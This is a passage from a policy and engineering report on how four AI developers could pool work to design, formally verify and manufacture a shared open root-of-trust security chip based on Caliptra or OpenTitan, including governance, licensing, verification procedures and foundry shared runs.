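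Some information will have to stay confidential, including the foundry's PDK, the members' private annexes, details of accelerators, and attack findings that members have not yet had time to act on. Export controls on intrusion software make an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities, but a report might also contain controlled details of an unpublished product. The pool should keep a separate access list for each of these items, and its attack reports should refer to the public design wherever possible.

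The manufactured chips remain subject to export controls despite publication. Sanctions and other restrictions may also still limit which companies American engineers can help privately. If a company on a US restricted list asks why its copy of the chip fails a test, the engineers should get legal advice before answering.

The strongest objection to publishing is that foreign governments and companies can use the work too. This matters less for a security chip than for an accelerator, because a security chip adds no computing power and a rival state must be able to examine it to trust its output. But politicians may not accept the distinction. In 2023, several members of Congress urged the government to restrict American work on RISC-V, the open instruction set that OpenTitan's processor core uses, because Chinese companies were benefiting from it. The organisation behind RISC-V had already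 moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly to reassure members who worried about American trade policy. Four developers that rely on the exclusion for published work should watch for attempts to narrow it, and keep enough records of nationality and access to continue working if Congress or the Commerce Department narrows it.

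## Building and verifying one common design

The four developers could base their security chip on Caliptra or OpenTitan, two roots of trust that competing companies have already built and published. Caliptra is the closest precedent for the pool. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it, and each competes with at least one of the others in accelerators, cloud services or both.

### How Caliptra began

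According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft and Google each asked AMD for a different root of trust in the chips they bought, and AMD tried to get its customers to agree on one design. The project's founders published a first specification in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Two months later the project joined CHIPS Alliance (2022), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open chip designs.

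None of the founders seems to have expected the block to win customers. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a product security director at AMD, said it was about consistency rather than differentiation. The founders also kept it small. The core of Caliptra fingerprints software and attests to the chip's identity, while other components handle updates and recovery. Microsoft's Bryan Kelly said he had often seen good security technology weaken as managers put other features inside the same protected boundary.

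Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip, but the four developers want a separate chip on the server board. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification acknowledges that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate root of trust by inserting a device into the wiring. Such a device could show the security chip genuine firmware while the accelerator loads something else. The developers would eventually also need a block inside the accelerator for claims that have to hold against the server's owner. A could add one to its own design, but B, C and D would have to ask their suppliers.

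### What the block does at start-up

The start-up code documentation in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out a long sequence, which comes down to eight steps:

1. The surrounding chip powers up and starts Caliptra before almost anything else. It reads its fuses, which are bits that the factory sets permanently, and copies the values Caliptra needs into Caliptra's registers. One value is a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys.
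2. Caliptra runs its first code from read-only memory. The code tests each cryptographic algorithm on an input whose correct output it already has.
3. The hardware decrypts the chip's unique secret and places it in the key vault, a store that software cannot read. It then clears the registers that held the encrypted secret and the decryption key.
4. The code derives the manufacturer's identity for this chip from the secret, then erases the secret from the vault.
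5. It mixes in a random value that the owner can add after delivery, which produces a second identity. The first identity signs a certificate for the second, and the code erases the first identity's private keys.
6. Caliptra's main firmware arrives. The code checks the accompanying public keys against the fingerprint from step 1, then checks the signatures, the firmware's own fingerprint and its version number. The version check stops an attacker from bringing back an old release with a known flaw.
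7. The code derives a new key from the second identity, the firmware's fingerprint and the chip's security state, which includes whether debugging is locked. It then starts the firmware.
8. The firmware collects fingerprints of the other software on the chip and signs them on request to produce an attestation.

The owner's random value protects against theft of the secret before delivery. A thief who copied the secret at the factory could imitate the manufacturer's identity but not derive the owner's. The owner still has to take care when first registering the new identity, because the thief could try to register a forged one then.

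Including the security state in key derivation helps reveal an open debug port. To open the port on a production chip, an engineer has to sign a random number from the chip with two different signature algorithms. Unlocking debugging changes the keys the chip derives, so its attestations no longer match those of a chip whose port is closed. This does not help if a voltage glitch opens the port without changing the recorded state.

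### Release 2.1, the founders' votes and adoption

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced release 2.1 in October. The release added ML-KEM, a way of agreeing on encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers, and protected it against attackers who measure the chip's power use or timing. It also added L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Google, Microsoft and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed L.O.C.K. together.

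The announcement also covers quantum-resistant signatures and streaming boot, in which another component sends in the firmware at start-up. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's slides, *Caliptra*, lists both features under release 2.0, so release 2.1 added less than the announcement suggests.

The block is now larger than its founders first intended. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that the original was well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography and storing and moving keys. The subsystem now includes the update and recovery functions that the core had left out. The project still keeps the core separate so that a chip maker can use it alone, but someone has to verify the rest of the subsystem for everyone who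 uses it.

Anyone can contribute to Caliptra after signing a contributor licence agreement, and anyone can attend its meetings or put the block in a chip. The four founding companies form a committee that decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, it takes three companies to approve a change and two to block one. The committee also decides how the project runs and who may use the Caliptra name. Control of the name matters because the open licence lets anyone alter the code, while the specification expects chip makers to adopt it unmodified.

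OpenTitan's *Technical Charter* is stricter and requires a unanimous vote of the steering committee on the roadmap, so one company can delay all the others. The four AI developers would probably do better with Caliptra's rule for new features. Under that rule, a two-two split would leave the design unchanged, which is a sensible default for a security chip. Repairs to known flaws shouldn't wait for a vote.

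It is harder to establish which shipping chips contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own silicon in 2024, with AMD following soon after. SemiAnalysis also expected the two cloud companies to require Caliptra from suppliers. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" in a post but names no chips there. Axiado, which makes security processors for servers, says its TCU design includes the block, but this does not establish how many chips it has sold. It is unclear whether any founder's shipping product contains Caliptra.

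Chip makers rarely list every block in their products, so their silence about Caliptra is only weak evidence of slow adoption. A buyer could check whether a chip uses it by reading the chip's identity certificate, which the specification requires to include the name "Caliptra". But a public list of the chips that use Caliptra, with the exact release in each, would be much more useful to a pool meant to convince outsiders.

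### OpenTitan's seven years

OpenTitan is the better starting point for the four developers' board because it produces a separate chip. Its organisation also suits them, because the non-profit lowRISC has in-house engineers for the full range of work, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project*.

OpenTitan launched publicly in 2019. The University of Cambridge, where lowRISC originated, credits the first commercial-quality chip to five years of collaboration and investment. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton had begun making production chips by February 2025. Chromebooks with the chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year.

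Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports code and functional coverage above 90%, both for individual blocks and for the whole chip, and more than 40,000 tests every night. Code coverage measures how much of the RTL the tests exercise, and functional coverage measures how many of the situations on the engineers' own list they reach. Both help find gaps, but neither measures how many bugs remain. A test can exercise the line that opens the debug port without checking whether the port should have opened, and functional coverage doesn't fall when the tests miss a situation that nobody listed. The results are Google's own, though outsiders can inspect the code and tests. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* separately covers attacks on the finished chip.

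The pool plans 60 engineer-years of common work over two years, which is credible only if the four developers start from an existing design and change little of it. OpenTitan took seven years, though it was the first project of its kind and part of that time went into methods that a successor can reuse. If the developers add location checks, new sensors and functions of a guarantee processor to the first version, their schedule would probably be closer to OpenTitan's.

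Google lists "retention of expertise regardless of employer" among the benefits of working in the open, as does lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*. An engineer who leaves one partner for another can keep working on the same code. This would help the four developers considerably, since they recruit from one another and cannot safely promise to stop.

The two projects have started to share design blocks and engineers. Engineers are adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes work by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft to extend the block-level tests for Caliptra 2.2, including those for its encryption engine and processor core. This is a good use of scarce verification engineers. But a buyer who uses OpenTitan chips in half its servers and Caliptra chips in the rest, hoping that a flaw will affect only one half, may get the same encryption engine in both.

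### A verification procedure for the shared chip

The members first agree on a specification and a threat model, which lists what the chip protects, from whom, and how. Caliptra's threat model is a good template. For each secret, it lists the required protection, the attacker's skill level, the route of attack and the defence. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker already controls all the changeable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware.

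The developers can't adopt it as is, because it excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. That limit is reasonable for a cloud company worried about tampering in transit, but less so when the suspected attacker owns the server and can remove a few chips to attack elsewhere.

Next comes the verification plan, which assigns each requirement a method and a test for completion before anyone knows how well the design will do. Part of it might look like this:

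| Requirement | Method | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| The debug port stays closed in production mode | Simulation with resets at random moments, and a formal proof from the first tick | The proof is complete and a second engineer has accepted its assumptions |
| Unprivileged code cannot read a key | Formal proof, and a review of every path out of the key store | No path lacks either a proof or a written reason |
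| Old firmware does not start | Simulation, then real firmware on an FPGA | Engineers have tried versions just below, at and above the limit |
| A voltage drop does not open the port | Laboratory attack on the finished chip | The laboratory reports to the members |

Engineers then simulate the RTL. Antmicro, an engineering company that works on Caliptra's tools, describes testing the processor core with a program that generates random sequences of instructions. The tests run each sequence on the simulated core and on a separate software model of it, and compare the two after every instruction.

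The core performs division in the background. If a later instruction overwrites the result before the division finishes, the core cancels the division, and the comparison no longer works. Antmicro inserted idle instructions so that the division always finishes. Those tests then never exercise a cancelled division, so someone has to write another test that does. Shared test suites probably contain many adjustments like this, and the members who inherit them need to know why each exists.

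The pool might require tests to cover 95% of the code and 100% of the listed security situations, with a written explanation for anything missed. The explanations matter more than the percentage, because if their number rises sharply in the last weeks before a release, the team is probably explaining away untested parts to meet the date.

Random tests also find rare faults slowly. Suppose a fault appears only when a 32-bit register holds one particular value, and each of 40,000 nightly tests tries 1,000 random values. The register has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the tests would take an average of 107 nights to hit the right one. With a 64-bit register, they would take more than a billion years. A formal tool may find such a fault in minutes because it doesn't try the values one by one. The pool should therefore assign its few formal specialists to the properties that protect keys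 and the debug port.

The next step is to run the design with its real firmware on an FPGA or an emulator, a large machine built to imitate chips. If start-up takes 10 million clock ticks and a simulator runs 1,000 ticks a second, each start takes nearly three hours in simulation. An FPGA running at 10 million ticks a second takes one second, so engineers can restart the design thousands of times with different firmware. But an FPGA has different memory, fuses and electrical behaviour from the final chip, so it is poorly suited to testing glitch detectors.

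At sign-off, the members decide whether a fixed version is ready. According to Bryankel, each Caliptra release must pass checks on signals that cross between parts with different clocks or resets, where a correct-looking design can behave unpredictably. Outside firms formally verify the design, the founders' own teams also check it, and the project publishes its test benches, test cases and coverage reports. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, also reviewed the start-up code and firmware, and reported that the project had correctly fixed all the issues NCC found.

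The four developers could follow the same practice. They should also redo every proof and test that depends on a part changed after sign-off, however small the change. A member with an approaching launch will press for an exception, so the independent chair should decide whether to grant one, without being told the launch date.

### One property, from a sentence to a proof

The requirement that unprivileged code can never read a key becomes a short assertion in SystemVerilog, the usual language for RTL and its tests:

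```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (read && in_key_range && !privileged) |=> (data == 0));
```

In words, whenever something unprivileged reads an address in the key's range, the data returned on the next clock tick is zero.

Small changes in wording can make the assertion nearly useless. A 64-byte key fills sixteen 4-byte registers, so an assertion about only the first address leaves fifteen unchecked. An assertion that the data "does not equal the key" would pass a design that returns the key with one bit flipped. Engineers also often switch assertions off during a reset to avoid false alarms, which leaves reads interrupted by a reset unchecked. If a typo means `in_key_range` can never be true, the formal tool reports success without checking anything. The engineer should therefore also have the tool generate an example in which unprivileged code attempts the read.

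Even a well-written proof leaves out a lot:

- The key could leave by another route, such as the debug port, a circuit that copies memory without the processor, or an encryption engine that writes intermediate results to a readable register.
- Privileged firmware can still read the key, and a bug in it could send the key anywhere.
- The proof takes the `privileged` signal as given. If the signal is wrong, the proof still holds but the key is exposed.
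- Power use, timing and voltage glitches are outside the model.
- The proof concerns the RTL. Engineers later add test circuits that let the factory read out the chip's internal state, and these could expose the key unless someone disables them.

A stronger property covers several routes at once. The engineer gives the tool two copies of the design that are identical except for the key, and uses it to prove that unprivileged code gets the same outputs from both. Any difference means some information about the key has escaped. But signatures are supposed to depend on the key, so the engineer has to exempt them, and each exemption may conceal a leak. The proof is also harder because the tool has to handle two copies of the design at once.

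Both open designs make the task easier by removing the exception for privileged code. In Caliptra, software selects a numbered slot in the key vault, and the encryption engine uses the key without exposing it to the software. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* documentation likewise describes keys locked inside a hardware key manager and hidden from software. The engineer can therefore delete `!privileged` from the assertion, since a bug in privileged firmware can misuse a key but can't copy it.

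### The integration gap

A verified block can still fail if someone connects it wrongly. Suppose A puts the shared block inside its accelerator and, to speed up early testing, wires the `privileged` signal permanently to "yes". If nobody removes the wire, every program on the accelerator counts as privileged and can read the key, even though the proof remains valid. B, C and D use the separate chip, but they can make similar mistakes on their boards, such as connecting the debug pins to a cable that technicians use.

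Antmicro found a fault of this kind in the design around Caliptra's processor core. Engineers connected ordinary debugging software to a simulation of the complete design, as a technician would connect it to a chip. The software could not reach the peripherals because one of the debug unit's connections led nowhere. This fault was easy to notice because it blocked access that should have worked, whereas a wrong connection that allowed too much access would cause no error message.

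Caliptra depends on the surrounding chip for much of its data. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, that chip's start-up code reads the fuses and copies their values into Caliptra. If it copies the wrong minimum version number, Caliptra may accept old firmware. The surrounding chip may also have to fingerprint its own early software and pass the results to Caliptra. Caliptra's table of threats includes a chip that passes false fingerprints, but gives no defence against it. Caliptra would sign the false fingerprints, and the attestation would look normal.

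The specification also leaves physical design, analogue circuits, foundry-specific parts, factory testing and certification to the chip maker. This gap is hard for members to close together, partly because they compete and will not show each other the accelerator designs that the common design connects to. Each member therefore has to check its own side of the connections, using tests that the pool supplies.

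| | What travels with the block | What each member must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Threat model, and every assumption about the surroundings | Check each assumption against its own chip or board |
| Simulation | Tests, test benches, coverage results and explanations of gaps | Run the suite again, then test resets, fuses, buses and debug connections in the complete system |
| Formal proofs | Properties, assumptions and scripts | Prove that its own logic satisfies the assumptions |
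| Clocks and resets | Permitted frequencies and the order of start-up | Repeat the crossing checks with its own clocks |
| Firmware | Source code, signed files and their fingerprints | Start the complete system with its own software and compare every fingerprint |
| Physical protection | Advice on layout and sensors | Check the layout and timing, and have a laboratory attack the result |
| Known faults | A dated list for each release | Decide which ones affect it, and record why |

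Caliptra already has much of what is in the left-hand column. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation*, a copy of the project's index, lists testing overviews for individual blocks, proofs for one of the encryption engines, and coverage documents for the firmware.

The item in the formal row does the most to close the gap. When the pool proves that unprivileged code can't read the key, it assumes that the `privileged` signal is correct. A's engineers then turn that assumption into an assertion about the accelerator, that the signal is on only when the request came from privileged code. The permanently wired "yes" would fail this check at once. The method works only if the pool has written down every assumption, including those that seemed too obvious to mention.

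Each member should report its wiring mistakes to the pool without revealing the design around them. If C connected the reset line wrongly, the specification was probably unclear, and B may have done the same. The core team can turn each report into a new test. If four companies integrate the chip and none reports a mistake, they are more likely to be hiding mistakes than to have made none. Private changes to the shared RTL are an equally bad sign, because the published proofs and tests no longer apply to that member's chip.

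### Sharing the tools

Licences for EDA tools limit what the pool can share. The terms are private and vary, but a licence usually covers one company's staff and a fixed number of copies running at once. A secondee from B therefore may not be able to use B's licence for the pool's work, and D can't simply borrow A's. The non-profit needs its own licences, and its contracts should say that secondees and contractors can use them and that it may publish the results.

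Running many copies of a simulator at once can be expensive because each copy may need a licence. If each of 40,000 nightly tests takes ten minutes, the tests take about 6,700 hours in total, and finishing them in ten hours requires about 670 simulators running at once.

Open-source tools avoid this cost and let outsiders repeat the work. Antmicro lists Verilator for simulation, Verible for checking the style and structure of code, and cocotb for writing tests in Python. When Antmicro described this work, apparently in 2023, open tools could not yet run test benches written in UVM, the industry's standard method, which Caliptra uses. Antmicro was working on this, so support may have improved since. Developers could sensibly run as many tests as possible on open tools and keep licensed tools for UVM, difficult proofs and final sign-off.

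Antmicro also describes a way to mix both kinds on common servers. An engineer submits a change through the public repository, and machines the project controls run the tests. Outsiders see only the results, such as a pass, a failure or a coverage figure. The licensed tools never leave those machines, and D gets the same nightly tests as A. The pool should ask each vendor whether its licence allows outsiders to trigger runs. A core engineer should also approve outside changes before they are tested, because a malicious change could try to copy the tools or other confidential files.

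This arrangement is good enough for the four developers, who can inspect the servers. It is less convincing to a rival government, which would see that a test passed but could not repeat it without buying the same tool. The tests that support the most important claims about the chip should therefore run on open tools, even if that takes longer.

### AI-assisted verification and who checks it

Most verification teams already use some AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. Participants used it mainly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage. The main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, the quality and availability of data, and trust in its results, rather than cost.

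The survey behind the 82.8% figure counts older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, as well as language models. The reported benefits, mainly higher productivity and faster debugging, are the participants' own assessments, and Siemens sells tools of this kind. The published findings also give no error rates for AI-written tests, and even a low industry average might not apply to a security chip.

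The pool would have to measure error rates itself, and it should count different errors separately. If a model writes an incorrect property and the formal tool rejects it, an engineer loses perhaps an hour. A property that passes for the wrong reason is much worse, because everyone believes the design has passed a valid check. Suppose the tool proves 450 properties written by a model. A specialist reads 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds 5 that would also pass on a broken design. That suggests about 45 of the 450 are bad, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, or roughly 15 to 100 properties. A specialist should read every one of the few dozen properties that protect keys and the debug port.

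The planted flaws that the members use to compare review teams would also show how many faults, and of what kinds, escape AI-written tests.

The model that writes the RTL should not also write the tests for it, because if it misreads the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass. A person or a different model should write the properties from the specification, without seeing the RTL. A formal tool then checks the RTL against the properties. Formal tools have bugs, so for the most important properties the pool could repeat the proof with another vendor's tool. People still have to judge whether the properties express what the members meant, but reading a few pages of properties and assumptions is far less work than reading the whole design.

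The four developers have an unusual advantage here because each has its own models. A's model could write tests, and C's could look for what those tests miss. The two models' errors would not be fully independent, because both have probably learned from much of the same public code. Any of the models can be given the public design, but a private annex can go only to models that no rival hosts, since a copy may otherwise remain on the rival's servers.

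Competition could also distort the results, because members will want to advertise it when their models find many flaws and hide it when the models miss an obvious one. The core team should therefore run the comparisons itself, record misses as well as finds, and stop members from choosing which results count.

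## Getting shared chips manufactured

Once the four developers have a verified design, they need a factory. How hard it is to find one depends mostly on whether the security function goes inside each member's accelerator or on a separate chip. A block inside an accelerator has to use the same manufacturing process as the rest of the accelerator, usually one of the newest and most heavily booked. A separate chip can use an older process because it only has to check firmware, hold keys and sign statements.

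### Inside the accelerator or beside it

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares building a security block into the accelerator with adding a separate security chip, and finds the built-in block more secure. Signals that never leave the chip are very hard to tamper with. Because the block shares its masks with the accelerator, nobody can divert a batch of accelerators before the security part is added. A separate chip is easier to disconnect, so the two chips may need to be enclosed together in a tamper-resistant casing.

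The built-in block would take much longer to arrive. Petrie and Aarne guess that chipmakers would need one to four years from when they start work to add it to all the leading accelerator designs. The new accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The first range is very rough, partly because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The second would be longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly.

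Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a secure processor and enclosure added to existing hardware would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Their appendix gives a low-confidence estimate of two to five years for the same kind of device, assuming political support like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Institute for Progress allows three years for a prototype alone. Two to three years therefore looks optimistic for the full device, but more realistic for the four developers' first chip, which has no enclosure and starts from an existing design.

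A separate security chip can also be added to servers already in use. Petrie and Aarne point to the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in card for managing a server, which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. C could put the security chip on such cards and swap them into servers in its own data centres. However, the card is not on the main data path, so an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

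An older process won't be good enough if the chip has to inspect data on its way to the accelerator. Network controllers in current AI servers handle up to 800 gigabits per second, and a guarantee processor in that position would have to match that speed. The members should decide early whether they want a later version to do this inspection, because moving to another process requires a new layout, new memories and fuses, and another round of laboratory attacks.

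### How designs share a wafer

A foundry builds a chip in layers, projecting light through a patterned plate, or mask, to print each one. A set of masks costs the same whether the customer wants fifty chips or a million. On a multi-project wafer, the organiser places several customers' designs side by side on one set of masks, so each exposure prints all of them. The foundry then saws up the wafer, and each customer gets its own chips. Customers generally pay by the area their design occupies. According to Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, sharing cuts the cost of a prototype run to 10% or even 5% of the full price.

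Europractice, a European service that books places on such runs, publishes many of its prices. The table applies its standard 2026 prices to the security chip, excluding packaging and testing. The chip areas are illustrative, because the same circuit takes up more room on an older process.

| Process | Assumed chip area | List price | One run | Each of four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMC 40 nm | 15 mm² | €70,500 per 4 × 4 mm block | €70,500 | €17,625 |
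| GlobalFoundries 22 nm | 6 mm² | €17,820 per mm² | €106,920 | €26,730 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 4 mm² | €27,500 per mm² | €110,000 | €27,500 |

Small changes in a chip's size can affect the price more than the choice of process. A 40-nanometre chip measuring 4.1 by 4.1 millimetres would not fit in one UMC block and would need four, costing €282,000. On GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process, the minimum charge covers 4 mm², so shrinking the chip below that saves no money.

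Sharing one of these runs is worthwhile mainly because all four developers then test identical chips, and one team deals with the foundry instead of four. The savings are a weak reason to cooperate. Even the most expensive run costs well under 1% of the pool's $32 million budget for design and review, and the developers would spend only about €320,000 more in total if each booked a separate 22-nanometre run.

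A respin costs another €106,920 at the same foundry, but the delay is a much bigger problem. Under Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026), a design submitted for the 22-nanometre run of 3 March at TSMC, the largest foundry, should come back as chips around 30 May. The deadline for reserving a place on the September run is 25 May, five days before those chips arrive, and the guidelines prohibit backup reservations. If engineers find a fault in June, the next run they can book is on 3 November, and the corrected chips arrive around 30 January 2027.

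That is eight months after the first ones. Over eight months the pool's 16 core engineers cost about $4.3 million. This is an upper limit on the cost of the delay, since they would have other useful work to do, but it is large enough that the members should not skimp on checking to make an earlier run. GlobalFoundries may be quicker. It has eight registration deadlines for its 22-nanometre process in 2026 and wants the final layout within six weeks of each.

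Shared runs are a poor way to make chips in volume because other customers' chips take up most of each wafer. A foundry exposes a 300-millimetre wafer about 80 times, so a design that appears once in each exposure yields about 80 chips. If the pool fills the whole wafer with its own 6 mm² chip, it gets roughly 10,000. An order of 100,000 chips would therefore take about 1,250 shared wafers or ten dedicated ones. Forschungsfabrik Mikroelektronik's *Multi Project Technologies*, from a German research network, recommends shared runs for prototypes, for checking individual blocks and for low-volume manufacturing.

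For volume production, the pool has to buy its own masks. Working backwards from Europractice's percentages suggests a rough estimate of €1.1–2.1 million for a full run, though the saving depends on how much of the wafer a design uses. Tech Design Forum's *Share and share alike*, written when 32-nanometre masks were still a forecast, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude, about $1.5 million for a 65-nanometre set.

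Sharing a full production run saves a lot of money, especially for small members. Suppose the four members need 100,000 chips in total, of which D needs 5,000. Split equally across all the chips, the full run costs €11 to €21 per chip. If D paid for its own run, it would cost €214 to €428 per chip.

The extra wafers are cheap by comparison. The trade news site SemiMedia puts a 7-nanometre wafer at about $10,000, and an older process should cost less, so ten more would add at most $100,000 before packaging and testing. The pool could sensibly order double and keep the spares. Members would then have less reason to reveal when they need chips, and a poor batch would not make them argue over who gets too few. But if an evaluator later finds a flaw in the hardware, the pool will have to scrap the whole stockpile.

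### Why a free place is not enough

A foundry's secrecy rules may prevent it from serving a pool even when it has room on its next run. Engineers cannot lay out a chip without the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's confidential description of what its process can make. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The Challenges Of Group Design Projects*, Vikram Bhatia of the chip-design software company Synopsys says foundries put new and small organisations through legal and security checks before releasing a PDK. He gives two months as an example of the wait.

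The confidentiality agreement normally covers one company and its own staff. The pool's secondees still work for the members, and the foundry may not want them to see its files, particularly if A builds its accelerator at a competing foundry. The restriction also covers anything that reveals the PDK's contents, including the finished layout. So although the pool can publish its RTL, it generally can't publish the layout made from that RTL, or even show the layout to all four members.

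Similar trouble arises with the blocks that the pool buys from other suppliers rather than designs, which for the security chip will probably include memories, a clock generator and fuses. Suppliers often license such a block to one company for one product, so a licence that A already holds doesn't cover a chip that D will use. The pool needs a licence in its own name that allows it to supply every member and sell to outsiders.

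The suppliers also keep the contents of these blocks confidential. The customer often leaves a gap of the right shape in its layout, and the supplier sends the contents directly to the foundry. When this happens on a TSMC run, Europractice asks for the final layout two weeks early. It warns that TSMC can ask for a new submission over a minor typo or a missing file, and that delay may be enough to miss the run.

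Features vary even between factories running the same process. TSMC supports fuses on its 65-nanometre shared runs at only one factory, which handles three of the seven runs in the 2026 schedule. A security chip that keeps its settings in fuses would have to wait for one of those three runs.

Large customers also get better treatment. Foundries usually process wafers in batches of up to 25, and the pool's order of 100,000 chips would not fill one batch. SemiMedia reports that Apple is believed to get better prices from TSMC, while other companies' prices depend more on how much they order. A could ask its own foundry for a favour, but that would use up goodwill it needs for its accelerators. If A then expected to receive its chips before everyone else, the pool would be acting as A's supplier.

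The most practical workaround is for one design house to act for all four developers. It signs the PDK agreement, obtains the licences, produces the layout and places the orders, and the developers never see the foundry's files. CERN's *MPW and Small Volume Production services* describes a precedent in which the European physics laboratory organises shared runs and small production orders for many participants through its established relationships with Europractice and GlobalFoundries.

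A separate design house also avoids some everyday practical problems. Nick Kepler of Silicon Catalyst, which supports chip start-ups, told Semiconductor Engineering that his staff had worked in partners' buildings but could not use the partners' computer networks, which were open only to employees.

The other workaround is for the pool to publish foundry-neutral RTL, in which every foundry-specific part, such as a memory or a fuse, sits behind a standard interface. A can then put the block in its accelerator at one foundry while the others have a separate chip made elsewhere. Kepler describes something similar from his time at AMD, where competitors developed a manufacturing process together and each then transferred it to its own factories. But each layout needs its own timing checks and laboratory attack tests, so much of the work the pool meant to share has to be repeated.

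The four developers should use a design house for the separate chip and publish neutral RTL for use in A's accelerator and by outsiders. If members start asking the design house for private versions, the pool is splitting into four separate projects.

### Capacity in late 2026

Foundries seldom disclose how full each production line is, so public evidence on capacity comes largely from their customers. *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in June Broadcom described demand for its AI chips as "insatiable". Broadcom was speaking to investors and had an incentive to sound optimistic, but the AI developers that share it as a design partner are probably also competing for the same factories.

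Advanced packaging, which joins an accelerator to its stacks of memory, has been a second bottleneck since about 2023. A block inside an accelerator must go through both scarce steps, although it adds very little to the chip's area. It needs a place in the accelerator maker's schedule more than it needs capacity of its own. A maker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to delay a product for a customer's security feature.

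The separate chip needs neither an advanced process nor advanced packaging, but it may still have to wait for a place on a shared run. Europractice warns that several TSMC shared runs are "extremely loaded" and that it may have to keep a waiting list. The cause is probably demand from many small customers more than a shortage of factories, and booking early should avoid most of the wait. The newest TSMC process on Europractice's list, 7-nanometre, has two runs in 2026, while the 22-nanometre process has eight.

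### Routes open to a pool

A commercial shared run through a service such as Europractice is the obvious route for the first prototypes. Fraunhofer IZM's *Cost-effective and individualized advanced electronic packaging in small batches now available* explains that Europractice began in 1995 as a way to help small companies and research institutes make chips in small quantities. Europractice offers a discount to customers that meet certain conditions, but four large AI developers should budget for the standard price.

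Some factories also run cheaper programmes for open designs. IHP, a German research institute, has published the process design kit (PDK) for its 130-nanometre process. It charges €1,500 per mm² for open-source designs on the basic version of that process, or €1,000 if customers together book enough area. A test chip with just the start-up code and key store might take 20 mm² and cost €20,000–30,000. IHP quotes about six months from submission to finished chips.

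A 130-nanometre version would be too large and slow to be the members' main product. But anyone could read its layout as well as its RTL, so a rival government could practise comparing a real chip with its complete design. A complete public design is hard to get for a newer process at any price.

Public programmes look less useful for this chip. The EU's pilot lines mainly develop new manufacturing technology and offer it for trials, whereas the pool needs an old, well-understood process. The US Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons has eight regional hubs covering six technical areas. Nilesh Kamdar of Keysight, a design-software company that takes part in many of the hubs, described foundry access to Semiconductor Engineering as a possible next step for hub members. These programmes might train engineers or lend laboratory equipment, but what happened to Natcast is a good reason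 not to let one of them control the production schedule.

The Defense Department also accredits "trusted suppliers" for work from chip design and mask making to packaging and testing. Accreditation covers the security of the site and its staff, and how the supplier guards designs and parts. Using such a supplier could help if an American agency wanted the chip. But it narrows the choice of factories, may exclude foreign engineers, and doesn't establish that a particular chip is correct. Pentagon accreditation would also do little to reassure a rival government.

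Buying directly from a foundry makes sense once the design is stable. The pool, or its design house, opens an account, pays for its own masks and orders whole wafers. Europractice's partners also offer a route to volume production for some processes, so the pool might not have to change supplier after the prototype.

Any intermediary can fail, as Efabless did. This American company sold places on shared runs, mainly on a 130-nanometre process at the foundry SkyWater, and supplied a standard chip frame into which customers fitted their designs. It closed in March 2025 after failing to raise enough money. Customers of Tiny Tapeout, an educational project that booked its runs through Efabless, were still waiting for chips they had paid for. SkyWater was still operating, but the customers' agreements were with Efabless. The frame was open source, so other organisations could still use it.

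At little expense, the four developers can guard against becoming dependent on their design house. They should pay it in stages and have an independent agent hold the current layout, test programs and licences, with the foundry's permission to pass them to a named replacement. They should also test the handover once. If the design house keeps postponing the test, the developers should assume they could not replace it.

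### Checking the chips that arrive

The members should be able to trace each delivered chip back to the RTL they approved. Before manufacture, engineers with access to the foundry's files use formal tools to confirm that the final circuit behaves like the RTL, and other tools to confirm that the layout contains that circuit. They record a fingerprint of the layout file, and the foundry confirms that it received the same file. One of these engineers should come from the independent review firm, since the design house would otherwise be checking its own work.

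When the chips arrive, the members can run them to compare the start-up code with the published version and check timing and power use against the prototypes. These tests are quick and cheap, and they catch manufacturing faults and mix-ups between versions. They provide little evidence about deliberate sabotage, because a hidden circuit can stay inactive until it receives an input that no tester is likely to try.

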